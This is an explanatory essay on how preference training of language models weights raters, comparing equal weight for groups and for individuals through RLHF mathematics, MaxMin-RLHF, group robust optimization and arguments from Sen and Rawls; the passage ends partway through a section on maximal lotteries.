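# Equal Standing for Groups or for Individuals in Preference Training of Language Models

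## How preference training combines the judgments of many people

Preference training adjusts a language model to favour the responses that people chose in comparisons. It follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. The people who supply the comparisons disagree, but developers usually train one model to serve everybody, so some rule has to combine the many judgments into a single pattern of behaviour. Developers often adopt this rule without deliberately choosing it, because it is built into the training method.

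*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses the message "I'm struggling with a loss" to illustrate how chatbot users with different values want different replies. Some want a reply that affirms their faith, while others want a secular reply about healing taking time. Suppose 90 per cent of people want the secular reply, 10 per cent want the religious one, and the developer cannot tell who is asking. The model is then a shared policy, meaning that it gives everyone the same distribution of answers. If it always gives the secular reply, the 10 per cent who want the religious one never get it. If it gives the religious reply one time in ten, the outcome is proportional, meaning that each group gets its preferred reply about as often as its population share (its fraction of all the people concerned). If it gives each reply half the time, both groups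 get their preferred reply equally often, although one group is nine times the size of the other.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The training data is a long list of choices between two responses. For one early public dataset, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model. At each step the worker saw two possible responses and, in the helpfulness task, chose the more helpful and honest one. A record of this kind contains a prompt $x$, the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$, but not how strongly the worker preferred one to the other.

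Most methods interpret these choices through the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives every response a number, its reward $r$, and the chance that a person picks one response over another depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

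A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73 per cent chance for the better response, and a gap of 2.2 means 90 per cent.

Nobody observes the rewards, so developers estimate them. In reward learning they train a separate network, the reward model, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the following average over the dataset $D$:

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

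*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of openly available reward models, describes Bradley-Terry as still the dominant choice in open work of this kind.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model itself, the policy $\pi$, towards responses that earn a high reward. A learned reward has errors, and a policy that chases it without restraint will end up exploiting them. The objective therefore includes a penalty for straying from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model as it stood before this stage:

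$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions of responses are, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that distance is penalized. *WildTrace* (2026) describes one widely used algorithm for this step, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its groups are sets of responses to one prompt, not groups of people.

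Direct preference optimization leaves out the separate reward model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, set out the reasoning in a few steps. The penalised objective has a known solution: the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Any policy therefore implies a reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant that cancels in comparisons. Putting this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives an objective for the policy alone:

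$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Developers use both routes today. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, applies reinforcement learning with a Skywork reward model and runs this stage last to give the policy less time to exploit the reward. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a released model family trained with an online form of direct preference optimization, in which a reward model ranks pairs of newly generated responses. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, which route is better depends on the data, how expressive the model is and how well the assumptions fit. The choice matters much less for whose judgments count, because both losses are averages over the same comparisons.

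### Pooled data already carry weights

None of these formulas has a symbol for the rater. As *PEBS* (2026) points out, the standard pooled objective drops the annotator's index altogether. It does not follow that the objective is neutral between people. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, work out what it does with groups. Take one pair of responses. Let $p_g$ be the probability that a member of group $g$ picks the first response, and let $\eta_g$ be the group's share of the comparisons. The loss is smallest when the fitted preference equals

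$$p = \sum_g \eta_g\, p_g$$

The share $\eta_g$ thus acts as a group weight, the fraction of the training objective that a group's preferences receive. The group weights sum to one.

Suppose that, in the chatbot example, people who want the secular reply choose it 95 per cent of the time, people who want the religious reply choose the secular one 5 per cent of the time, and the two groups supply 90 and 10 per cent of the comparisons. The fitted preference for the secular reply is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.8. The effect of that gap on the trained model depends on $\beta$. If the reference model gives both replies equally often, the best policy gives the secular reply 86 per cent of the time at $\beta$ = 1 and 97 per cent of the time at $\beta$ = 0.5. At $\beta$ = 0.1, the value that Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used in their experiments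 in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, the odds are in theory about 76 million to one. The smaller group's share of the answers therefore falls from 14 per cent to almost nothing, although its weight in the comparisons stays at 10 per cent. Real training stops well short of that extreme but moves in the same direction.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, give a related result for a model that answers with the fitted probabilities, as when $\beta$ is 1. They assume that each person's utility is a linear function of fixed features and that training and deployment involve the same mix of queries. Pooled training then has exactly the same effect on people's welfare as drawing a labeller at random for each query and following that labeller's choice. Whoever chooses the labellers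 therefore also sets the weights, whether or not they intend to.

The sum holds for a single pair of responses. With three or more, one set of rewards generally cannot reproduce the choices of a mixed population, so the fit is a compromise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that this compromise ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. Shirali and colleagues show how this ranking can go wrong, using an example with three equally common types of reader. One type strongly wants long summaries (a reward of 4, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), another just as strongly wants short ones, and the last mildly prefers medium length (1, against 0 for the others). Short and long summaries each earn an average reward of 1.33 and medium ones earn 1, yet the pooled fit puts medium first. Comparisons only weakly reflect how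 much people care, because a person who cares four times as much about a response cannot choose it four times as often. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted reward as that of a "mythical" user, and prove that a model trained to please this user can give real users a far lower average reward than the best achievable.

Giving weight to a group's judgments also doesn't help the group if the comparisons leave out what it cares about, because a rater cannot choose, for example, a religious reply that no model offered. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 language models. Depending on the value, 60 to 80 per cent of the sets contained no response that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards economic and physical security.

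### Comparisons, persons and groups

A developer could give equal weight to every comparison, every person, or every group. Consider five raters, four from a majority and one from a minority, so that the population shares are 80 and 20 per cent. Each majority rater judges 10 pairs and the minority rater judges 60, for a total of 100 comparisons.

A useful yardstick here is per-person influence, a group's weight divided by its population share. It equals one for everybody when persons count equally.

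| What counts equally | Majority's weight | Minority's weight | Influence per majority member | Influence per minority member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each comparison | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Each person | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Each group | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 2.5 |

Under equal person weighting, a group's weight is proportional to its size. Equal group weighting gives every group the same fixed weight whatever its size, so a majority member has an influence of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and a minority member 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The minority member has 4 times as much influence, which matches the ratio of the group sizes. For the chatbot's 90/10 split, the ratio would be 9. Counting comparisons follows no such principle, because a group's weight depends on how many pairs its members happen to judge. The minority in the example gains only because its one member judged 60 pairs. If a majority rater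 had judged 60 and everybody else 10, the minority's weight would have been 0.10 and its influence 0.5.

The yardstick averages over a group, so it can hide differences between members. In that variant, the majority's influence would be 1.125 per member, but the prolific rater would have an influence of 3 and each of the other majority raters 0.5. Weighting groups equally does not by itself correct this imbalance. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024), for instance, a group's loss is an average over the group's comparisons, so a rater who contributes many comparisons can still dominate the group.

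Some preference datasets rely heavily on a few prolific raters. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes a system that answers questions using a web browser, reports that 56 contractors produced its training data (both demonstrations and comparisons) and that the top five provided about half of it. If we measure influence by dividing each person's share of the data by their share of the contractors, each of those five had an influence of about 5.6 and each of the others about 0.55. This tenfold difference is larger than the fourfold one that equal group weighting produces in an 80/20 population. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) reports that 20 people provided 80 per cent of the feedback in the dataset of Bai and colleagues.

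Some newer datasets appear to spread comparisons more evenly across people. In figures that Zhang and colleagues compiled, PRISM, a public dataset with details of its raters' backgrounds, has a median of 19 comparisons per person and a mean of about 18. Their own Community Alignment dataset has a median of 67 and a mean of about 65. Means this close to the medians suggest that no small group supplied most of the data. The Skywork reward models, however, rest on the judgments of fewer than 20 trained annotators, some of them authors of the work, whose labels then guided automatic labelling on a far larger scale. These annotators prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs they could not decide, which removed much of the disagreement before anybody could weight it. *Rufus-Air* took its reward from a Skywork reward model.

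The choice of unit matters more when the prolific raters in a dataset judge differently from the rest. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports one of its summary measures both ways, with each pair counting equally and with each annotator counting equally, and the results differ by less than one point in every category. Where the gap is larger, a developer can divide each rater's loss by the number of comparisons that rater supplied, as Sana and colleagues do. This gives the raters equal weight, but a further correction is needed to make them representative of the population.

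### Equal weight and equal outcomes

Weights say how much each group counts towards an aim, but not what the aim is. The average, or utilitarian, aim is to make people as well served as possible on average. If $s_g$ is a group's population share and $U_g(\pi)$ the average utility its members get from the model, the aim is

$$\max_\pi \sum_g s_g\, U_g(\pi)$$

Gölz and colleagues treat a high average as a minimal requirement for any method that has to serve a varied public. The max-min, or egalitarian, objective is to make the worst-served group as well served as possible:

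$$\max_\pi \min_g U_g(\pi)$$

Chakraborty and colleagues take this objective from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. In group-robust training, developers work towards it by continually shifting weight to the groups with the highest loss. The choice between an average and a minimum is separate from the choice between groups and individuals. Developers can average over groups with equal weights, or take a minimum over individuals, as in one of the protocols that Wojtowicz and colleagues derive.

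"Equal standing" for groups can therefore mean equal weight in the objective or equal quality of outcome, and one does not guarantee the other. Suppose that in the chatbot case the majority gets a utility of 0.9 from the secular reply and 0.2 from the religious one, while the minority gets 0.1 and 0.6. With equal group weights, the secular reply averages 0.5 and the religious reply 0.4, so the best policy always gives the secular reply. The majority then gets 0.9 and the minority 0.1, even though the groups have equal weight.

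The max-min objective leads to a different policy, which gives the secular reply one time in three and gives both groups a utility of about 0.43. For that policy to maximize a weighted average of the two groups' utilities, the weights must be unequal, at roughly 0.42 for the majority and 0.58 for the minority. Average utility across persons falls from 0.82 to 0.43.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a general version of this link between guarantees and weights. In their linear setting, guaranteeing every person a minimum level of welfare is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum that gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. The amount of extra weight depends on what the other people want and which answers are available, so a developer who promises equal outcomes cannot fix the weights in advance.

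## The case for giving groups equal standing

Pooled training gives more weight to a group that supplies more of the comparisons, even if a smaller group's preferences are just as clear. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, consider this unfair in itself. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common name for preference training with a reward model.) They attribute the unfairness to the training objective, so cleaner data and more careful raters would not remove it.

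Their experiment provides little evidence about the effect of group size. They simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers, and trained one reward model on everybody's choices. It agreed with the best-served group 56.2 per cent of the time and with the worst-served group 40.3 per cent. But each group had 20 raters, so size can hardly explain the gap, although they call one group the majority and the other two minorities. Chakraborty and colleagues provide better evidence, because they varied the sizes. When they mixed two groups of simulated users equally, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70 per cent of the time. With ten users from the first group for every one from the second, it was correct 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

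### Losing on every question

Democratic theorists worry more about persistent minorities than about groups that lose a single vote. A persistent minority loses repeatedly because its members disagree with the same majority on most questions. Majority rule is easier to accept when the losers on one question can expect to win on another, and a persistent minority can't expect that.

Suppose 100 people face 50 questions, and on each question 90 of them want one answer and 10 want another. If the 10 dissenters are a new random selection each time, each person gets their preferred answer on about 45 questions. If they are always the same 10 people, they never get the answer they want, while the other 90 always do. The number of satisfied preferences is 4,500 out of 5,000 in both cases, so a developer who looks only at the average will not notice the difference.

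Pooled training can produce the second pattern. In the chatbot example, a group with 10 per cent of the weight got almost none of the answers once $\beta$ was low, and the same can happen on every prompt where the two groups disagree. Raters can't trade support on one issue for help with another, as a minority in a parliament can, because they judge pairs of responses separately. A dissatisfied user can switch to another model much more easily than a citizen can move to another country. How much this helps depends on how far the other models differ, and the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues sampled tended to neglect the same values.

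The argument from persistence alone supports something weaker than equality between groups. The complaint is that a group's preference never wins, and a model that gave the religious reply one time in ten would partly address this. To justify equality, defenders also need the premise that how well a model serves a person should not depend on how many other people share that person's preferences. This premise has some appeal. Someone who is grieving and wants a religious reply needs comfort just as much whether 10 or 40 per cent of users are like her, and she has no control over how common her faith is.

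### A lower bound on what a group loses

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single reward model must fail a sufficiently distinct group to some degree. They measure the failure by an alignment gap. Let $\pi_u$ be the policy that would be best for group $u$ alone, and $\pi_{\text{pool}}$ the policy that results from the pooled reward. Let $F_u$ be the average reward by group $u$'s own standards, minus the usual penalty for straying from the reference model. The theorem is then

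$$F_u(\pi_u) - F_u(\pi_{\text{pool}}) \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2 L_\pi D^2}\;\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)$$

The left-hand side is what the group loses because the developer trained for everybody at once. On the right, $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the comparisons and $\epsilon$ measures how distinct its preferences are. The distance between two groups is the total variation distance between their choice probabilities. For a single pair of responses, this is the difference between the two groups' chances of picking the first response. If there are only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them. If there are more, $\epsilon$ is the amount by which group $u$'s distance from some reference group exceeds that of every other group. The theorem applies only when this amount is positive.

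The bound grows as the group's share shrinks because the pooled reward reproduces a weighted average of the groups' preferences. With two groups, $u$ and $v$, the fitted preference $p$ satisfies

$$p - p_u = (1-\eta_u)\,(p_v - p_u)$$

so it misses group $u$'s own preference by a fraction $1-\eta_u$ of the distance between the groups. In the chatbot example, the fitted preference of 0.86 misses the majority's 0.95 by 0.09, a tenth of the distance, and the minority's 0.05 by 0.81, nine tenths of it. The growth levels off for very small groups. The fraction rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as a group's share falls from 50 to 10 per cent, but only to 0.99 as it falls to 1 per cent. A group with a tenth of the comparisons is therefore already almost as badly placed as a group with none.

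The remaining terms convert a difference in preferences into a loss of reward:

- $D$ is an upper limit on the size of the features from which the model computes rewards (the proof assumes that rewards are linear in these features). When features are large, a small difference between two reward functions is enough to explain a large difference in choices, so the guaranteed loss is smaller.
- $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features. It is close to zero when the features barely vary in some direction, in which case two different reward functions can lead to nearly the same behaviour.
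- A high $\beta$ keeps every policy near the reference model, which limits what any group can gain or lose from training.
- $L_\pi$ is large when the policy gives some responses a very small probability.

The published bound needs correcting because its proof squares the mismatch between the pooled reward and the group's own reward but leaves $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ unsquared in the last line. This supports only a bound of $\epsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2$, which is smaller but still grows as the group's share shrinks. The proof assumes unlimited data, so the loss comes from the averaging, and more comparisons from the same mix of people would not reduce it.

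The theorem that Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result does not show that small groups deserve more weight simply for being small. In the proof, the "minority" is the group whose preferences are most distinctive, which need not be the smallest. A small group whose preferences fall in the middle may get no guarantee. If three groups pick the first response 10, 50 and 90 per cent of the time, $\epsilon$ is negative for the middle group whichever group serves as the reference. With two groups, the theorem applies to both, and the two misses always add up to the distance between the groups, so changing the weights only moves the miss from one group to the other. Equal weights in the chatbot example would change the misses from 0.09 and 0.81 to 0.45 each. The theorem does not settle the moral question of whether this is an improvement when the group that gains has a ninth as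 many members as the group that loses.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues propose a method that focuses on the worst-served group. The developer first learns a separate reward for each group, then trains one policy against all of these rewards. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) describes this method as the de facto framework for fairness between groups with different preferences.

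The first stage does not require anyone to say which group they belong to. The developer decides how many clusters to look for and sorts the raters by expectation-maximization, a standard technique for data in which group membership is hidden. It starts with one preliminary reward model per cluster and alternates between two steps:

1. For each rater, calculate how probable each reward model makes all of that rater's choices taken together, and assign the rater to the model that makes them most probable.
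2. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the raters now assigned to it, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

For example, suppose a rater has judged three pairs. The first reward model assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 to the choices she made, and the second assigns them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2. The products are about 0.50 and 0.04, so she joins the first cluster, and her comparisons then help retrain that cluster's model. The procedure stops when the assignments stop changing. In a test with two equally large clusters of simulated users, Chakraborty and colleagues found that every user was in the right cluster after the fourth round. This result does not show whether such clusters are the right groups to protect.

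Separate reward models do not yet settle how one policy should behave. Gopinadh and colleagues stop at this point: they train a reward model for each cluster and test how well it predicts choices, without training a policy. MaxMin-RLHF goes on to the objective

$$\max_\pi\; \min_u\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model of cluster $u$. In each round, the developer calculates the average reward that the current policy earns from every cluster and finds the cluster with the lowest. The policy then takes a step towards a higher reward for that cluster alone, by means of proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In the next round, the lowest cluster may be a different one.

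In the earlier chatbot example, the majority got a utility of 0.9 from the secular reply and 0.2 from the religious one, while the minority got 0.1 and 0.6. If the policy starts by always giving the secular reply, the minority is the lower cluster, so the updates push the policy towards the religious reply. Once more than two thirds of the answers are religious, the majority becomes the lower cluster and the updates reverse direction. Leaving aside the penalty, the policy therefore hovers around the mixture that gives both groups 0.43.

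This second stage does not take cluster size into account, so a cluster of ten people has the same claim on the next update as a cluster of ten thousand. Size still matters indirectly, because a small cluster provides few comparisons from which to learn its reward. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the protection weakened when the minority supplied less than about 20 per cent of the data, and they propose using everybody's comparisons to learn the features that groups have in common.

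Finding the worst-served cluster is difficult for a more basic reason. Bradley-Terry choices depend only on differences between rewards, so adding a constant to all of one cluster's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which cluster comes out lowest. Suppose the utilities above are learned rewards, and add 1 to both of the minority's. The minority now gets 1.1 from the secular reply and 1.6 from the religious one, so the majority is always the lower cluster, and the best policy always gives the secular reply. The same comparisons support both the policy that protects the minority and the policy that ignores it. Chakraborty and colleagues specify no common scale that would prevent this. A developer could set one by measuring each cluster's reward relative to its reward under the reference model. The worst-served cluster would then be the one that gained the least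 from training, which is not necessarily the one that is worst off.

### Group robust preference optimization

Ramesh and colleagues build the protection into direct preference optimization. Their method needs a group label for every comparison. For each group $g$, they calculate the ordinary loss $L_g(\pi)$ as an average over that group's comparisons, and then choose the policy that makes the largest of these losses as small as possible:

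$$\min_\pi\; \max_g\; L_g(\pi) \;=\; \min_\pi\; \max_{\alpha}\; \sum_g \alpha_g\, L_g(\pi)$$

On the right, the maximum is over all possible group weights $\alpha_g$. The two sides are equal because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and equals it when all the weight is on the worst group. Rewriting the problem this way makes it a game in which one player adjusts the policy to reduce the weighted loss and the other adjusts the weights to increase it.

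This form is useful because training can proceed in small steps on both sides. Each step of the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset and note its group $g$. Groups therefore come up in proportion to the number of comparisons they supplied.
2. Calculate the loss $\ell$ on this comparison and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_\alpha N \ell / N_g)$. Here $N$ is the total number of comparisons, $N_g$ is the number from group $g$, and $\eta_\alpha$ is a step size (unrelated to the shares $\eta_u$ above).
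3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to one again.
4. Change the policy to reduce the loss on this comparison, with a step proportional to $\alpha_g N / N_g$.

The multiplication in the second step makes the weights depend on all the losses so far. For example, a simplified version of the procedure could update two groups at once with a step size of 1. If both groups start with a weight of 0.5 and have losses of 0.4 and 0.9, their new weights are 0.38 and 0.62. If the losses stay the same for another round, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73. In practice, the extra weight should reduce the second group's loss, and the weights stop changing when the losses are equal or when one group has all the weight. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the procedure approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss if the loss is convex, as it is when the developer trains only the model's last layer. The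 proof does not cover training the full network.

Dividing by $N_g$ cancels the advantage of groups with more data. Suppose the majority supplied 900 comparisons and the minority 100. The algorithm draws majority comparisons nine times as often, but it multiplies each one by about 1.1 (1,000/900) and each minority comparison by 10 (1,000/100). On average, each group then affects the policy in proportion to its weight $\alpha_g$ alone. The correction depends on how many comparisons each group supplied, not on how many people it has among the raters or in the population.

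Losses depend only on differences between rewards, so the method avoids the arbitrary constant that affects MaxMin-RLHF. But a group's loss can be high because its members disagree with one another, as well as because the model serves them badly. Suppose one group picks the secular reply 95 per cent of the time, and another group is evenly split. The lowest possible loss is about 0.20 for the first group and 0.69 for the second. The model reaches 0.69 for the second group only by treating the two replies as equally good. Under a shared policy, treating them equally also minimises the worst-group loss, so the first group's clear preference has no effect on the model, even though the second group has no common preference to protect.

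The example assumes that the model cannot tell the groups apart, but Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's identity to the prompt, for instance as a short description, so the model can learn to answer each group differently. They prove that, if the choice of policy is unrestricted, the solution of a robust objective for reward maximisation gives every group the policy that would be best for it alone. The weights then matter only because real models have limited capacity and data. Where groups do not have to share a policy, much of the conflict between groups and persons disappears. It remains when the developer cannot tell who is asking, as in the chatbot example, or wants to give everybody the same answers.

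### From the worst-off person to the worst-off group

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), a theoretical analysis of training with several parties, compares the average objective with the max-min objective, which puts the worst-served group first. It finds that the error from limited data shrinks at the same rate under both. The mathematics therefore does not show that the worst-served group should come first, and choosing between the objectives is mainly a choice of social criterion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that methods such as MaxMin-RLHF make this choice more explicit, but that some of their connections to social choice theory are not yet settled practice.

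Chakraborty and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen for the egalitarian rule behind their objective, and describe the rule as "maximizing the minimum utility of all individuals". Their formula takes the minimum over groups instead of individuals, and they give no reason for the change.

In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) formulates the rule for persons. It judges a state of affairs by the utility of the worst-off person. A refined version, called leximin, breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. Sen's criticism of maximising total utility is also about persons. He imagines a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as somebody else. Maximising the total would also give this person less income, making him worse off in two ways. The criticism has force because one person has to live with both disadvantages, whereas nobody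 lives with a group's average utility.

Group averages can also direct help to the wrong people. Suppose a group of 90 contains 80 people with a utility of 0.9 and 10 people with a utility of 0.1, while each member of a group of 10 has a utility of 0.4. The large group's average is about 0.81, so a developer who follows the group rule will help the small group, even though the ten people who are worst off are all in the large one.

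When a model serves all members of each group equally well, the worst-off group consists of the worst-off people, so a rule that favours the worst-off group recommends the same policy as one that favours the worst-off person. This is probably the best defence of MaxMin-RLHF, since it does not assume that groups matter in their own right. It also explains why MaxMin-RLHF ignores group size, because a rule about the worst-off person already ignores how many people share that position. The defence is weaker when the model serves some members of a group better than others, and it does not extend to equal group weighting. Fixed, equal weights for groups of different sizes have no obvious counterpart in a rule that treats persons alike, so their supporters have to argue that groups themselves have a claim to equal weight.

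The philosopher John Rawls offers some support for reasoning about groups. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) assesses a society's basic institutions from the standpoint of representative persons, each standing for everyone in a certain social position. No workable theory could consider every occupation separately, so he counts only the starting places that people do not choose and that affect them from birth. For the most part, each person has two relevant positions, that of an equal citizen and a place in the distribution of income and wealth. Sex, race and culture also become relevant when basic rights depend on them. By analogy, a religious or ethnic minority might qualify as a relevant group in preference training, but people who happen to like short answers would not.

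Rawls also measures advantage by primary goods rather than utility, although Sen notes that others often attribute to him the rule about the worst-off person's utility. Primary goods are things people need whatever their plans are, such as rights, opportunities and income, and Rawls declines to compare how much satisfaction people get from them. A reward model estimates something much closer to satisfaction. Defenders of equal standing could answer that access to a capable assistant is becoming a means to many ends. That would support requiring the model to work adequately for every group, which is a more modest aim than maximizing the lowest reward.

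Finally, Rawls concedes that any way of defining the least favoured group is somewhat arbitrary. It could include everyone who earns about as much as an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median income and wealth. He can accept this because either definition would cover the people whom circumstances have treated worst. Developers cannot count on the same overlap, since the people worst served may be entirely different when users are grouped by religion than when they are grouped by preferred answer length.

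### Whether numbers should count

Many people will object that a benefit to 900 people matters more than a similar benefit to 100. If 1,000 people use the chatbot, switching from always giving the secular reply to the max-min policy leaves 900 of them worse off by 0.47 each and the other 100 better off by 0.33 each. The recommended policy would be the same if one group had 999 people and the other had one. This is hard to reconcile with the ideal that Sana and colleagues call "one person, one voice".

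Defenders of equal standing for groups can argue that supplying most of the comparisons is not like winning a vote. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors do not yield society's preferences. This objection is fair, but the natural remedy is a representative sample in which every person counts equally. Once the sample is representative, the objection gives no reason to ignore the size of groups.

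A stronger reply draws on Rawls's argument about a society with two groups, one more fortunate than the other. He argues that if we maximise a weighted average of their prospects, giving any weight to the more fortunate group means valuing further gains for people whom circumstances have already favoured, which is to "favor the more fortunate twice over". The argument applies here only if one group is at a disadvantage before preference training begins. Ramesh and colleagues found such a disadvantage when they compared survey answers from five countries. Before preference training, their model was already less accurate at ranking the preferred answers of some countries than of others. But the argument favours whichever group starts out worse served, and that group may be large.

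Defenders can also refuse to add up benefits across people, since no single person suffers the combined loss of the 900 majority members. Each of the 900 can compare their own claim with that of one minority member, and a person at 0.1 arguably has a more urgent claim than a person at 0.9. But each majority member loses more than each minority member gains, so the comparison favours the minority only if a low starting point adds enough urgency to outweigh that difference. The max-min objective in effect treats this urgency as unlimited, because any gain for the worst-off group, however small, outweighs any loss to the others that leaves them better off than that group. Sen says explicitly that his case against maximising the total assumes only that disadvantage should count for something, not that it must always prevail over the size of a benefit. A developer who accepts his reasoning has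 grounds to give the minority more than pooled training would, but may still conclude that 0.43 for everybody is too great a loss for the majority.

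## The case for giving individuals equal standing

The case for giving individuals equal standing starts from the point that a model's answers help or fail particular people, whereas a category has no needs of its own. Suppose two raters judge the same pairs with equal care, but one rater's judgments count nine times as much because fewer people share her label. The other rater can fairly ask what justifies the difference, since neither of them controls how many people share their label. Equal person weighting gives both the same say, whatever labels the developer uses.

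This is close to the premise behind equality between groups, that how well a model serves a person should not depend on how many others share her preferences. The difference is that the group premise concerns the quality of the service, while this one concerns a person's say in training. A developer often cannot secure both under a shared policy. In the chatbot example, serving the two groups equally well required weights of about 0.42 and 0.58, which give each member of the smaller group more than twelve times as much influence as each member of the larger one. With equal influence, the policy that is best on average always gives the secular reply, which serves the smaller group badly.

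### Persons and categories

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, defend weighting people equally in a related field. They ask what mix of characters a model should produce when many users request, say, a chief executive in the United States without specifying the character's sex or religion. They rely on a presumption of equality, citing the philosophers Isaiah Berlin and Stefan Gosepath. Under this presumption, every member of the public gets the same weight unless someone can defend a relevant distinction between members. Categories then receive shares proportional to their size, but only because each of their members counts equally.

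Equal category weighting does poorly by this standard. It gives more weight to each member of a small category without evidence that any of them has lost out, and so treats the category's small size as a shortfall. The result also depends on how the developer defines the categories. Suppose there are 90 secular people and 10 religious people, and each category gets half the weight. If the developer splits the secular category into 45 atheists and 45 agnostics, each of the three categories gets a third, and the secular share rises from 0.50 to 0.67 although nobody's views have changed. Equal person weighting gives secular people 0.90 and religious people 0.10 in both cases.

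The choice of target mix made a large difference when Zheng and colleagues scored 51,840 outputs from six models. Their score measures how far a model's mix of characters is from the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching the target from population shares to equal shares for each category changed the score by an average of 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the model.

Zheng and colleagues' argument carries over reasonably well to preference training. Because invented characters have no claims, they first have to argue that the public has a stake in how a model portrays it. Preference training doesn't need that step, since people who use a chatbot plainly have a stake in its answers. But a defender of group equality could rebut the presumption in favor of individuals, for instance with Rawls's argument about disadvantaged groups, and Zheng and colleagues describe their rule as "not a neutral fallback".

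### Majority, average and proportion

Counting people equally does not settle how to combine their preferences. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, by Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), gives an example that distinguishes three possible methods. Five people rank three colours. Three prefer blue to red and red to green, and the other two prefer red to green and green to blue. To compare the methods, suppose that everyone gets a utility of 1 from their first choice, 0.5 from their second and 0 from their third.

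| Version | Policy | Utility of the three who prefer blue | Utility of the two who prefer red | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | Always blue | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Average-welfare | Always red | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Proportional | Blue 60%, red 40% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Maura-Rivero and colleagues support the majoritarian version, in which the model should answer blue if most people put blue first. Standard preference training does not ensure this because it ranks responses by how often they win comparisons. Here, red wins 7, blue wins 6 and green wins 2. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two, so an option that nobody puts first changes the result.

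They propose the maximal lottery instead, a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in majority votes between pairs. If one response beats every other head to head, it gets a probability of 1. If majorities form a cycle, with red beating blue, blue beating green and green beating red by equal margins, each gets a probability of one third. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that searches for a policy no other policy can beat, approximates this rule.

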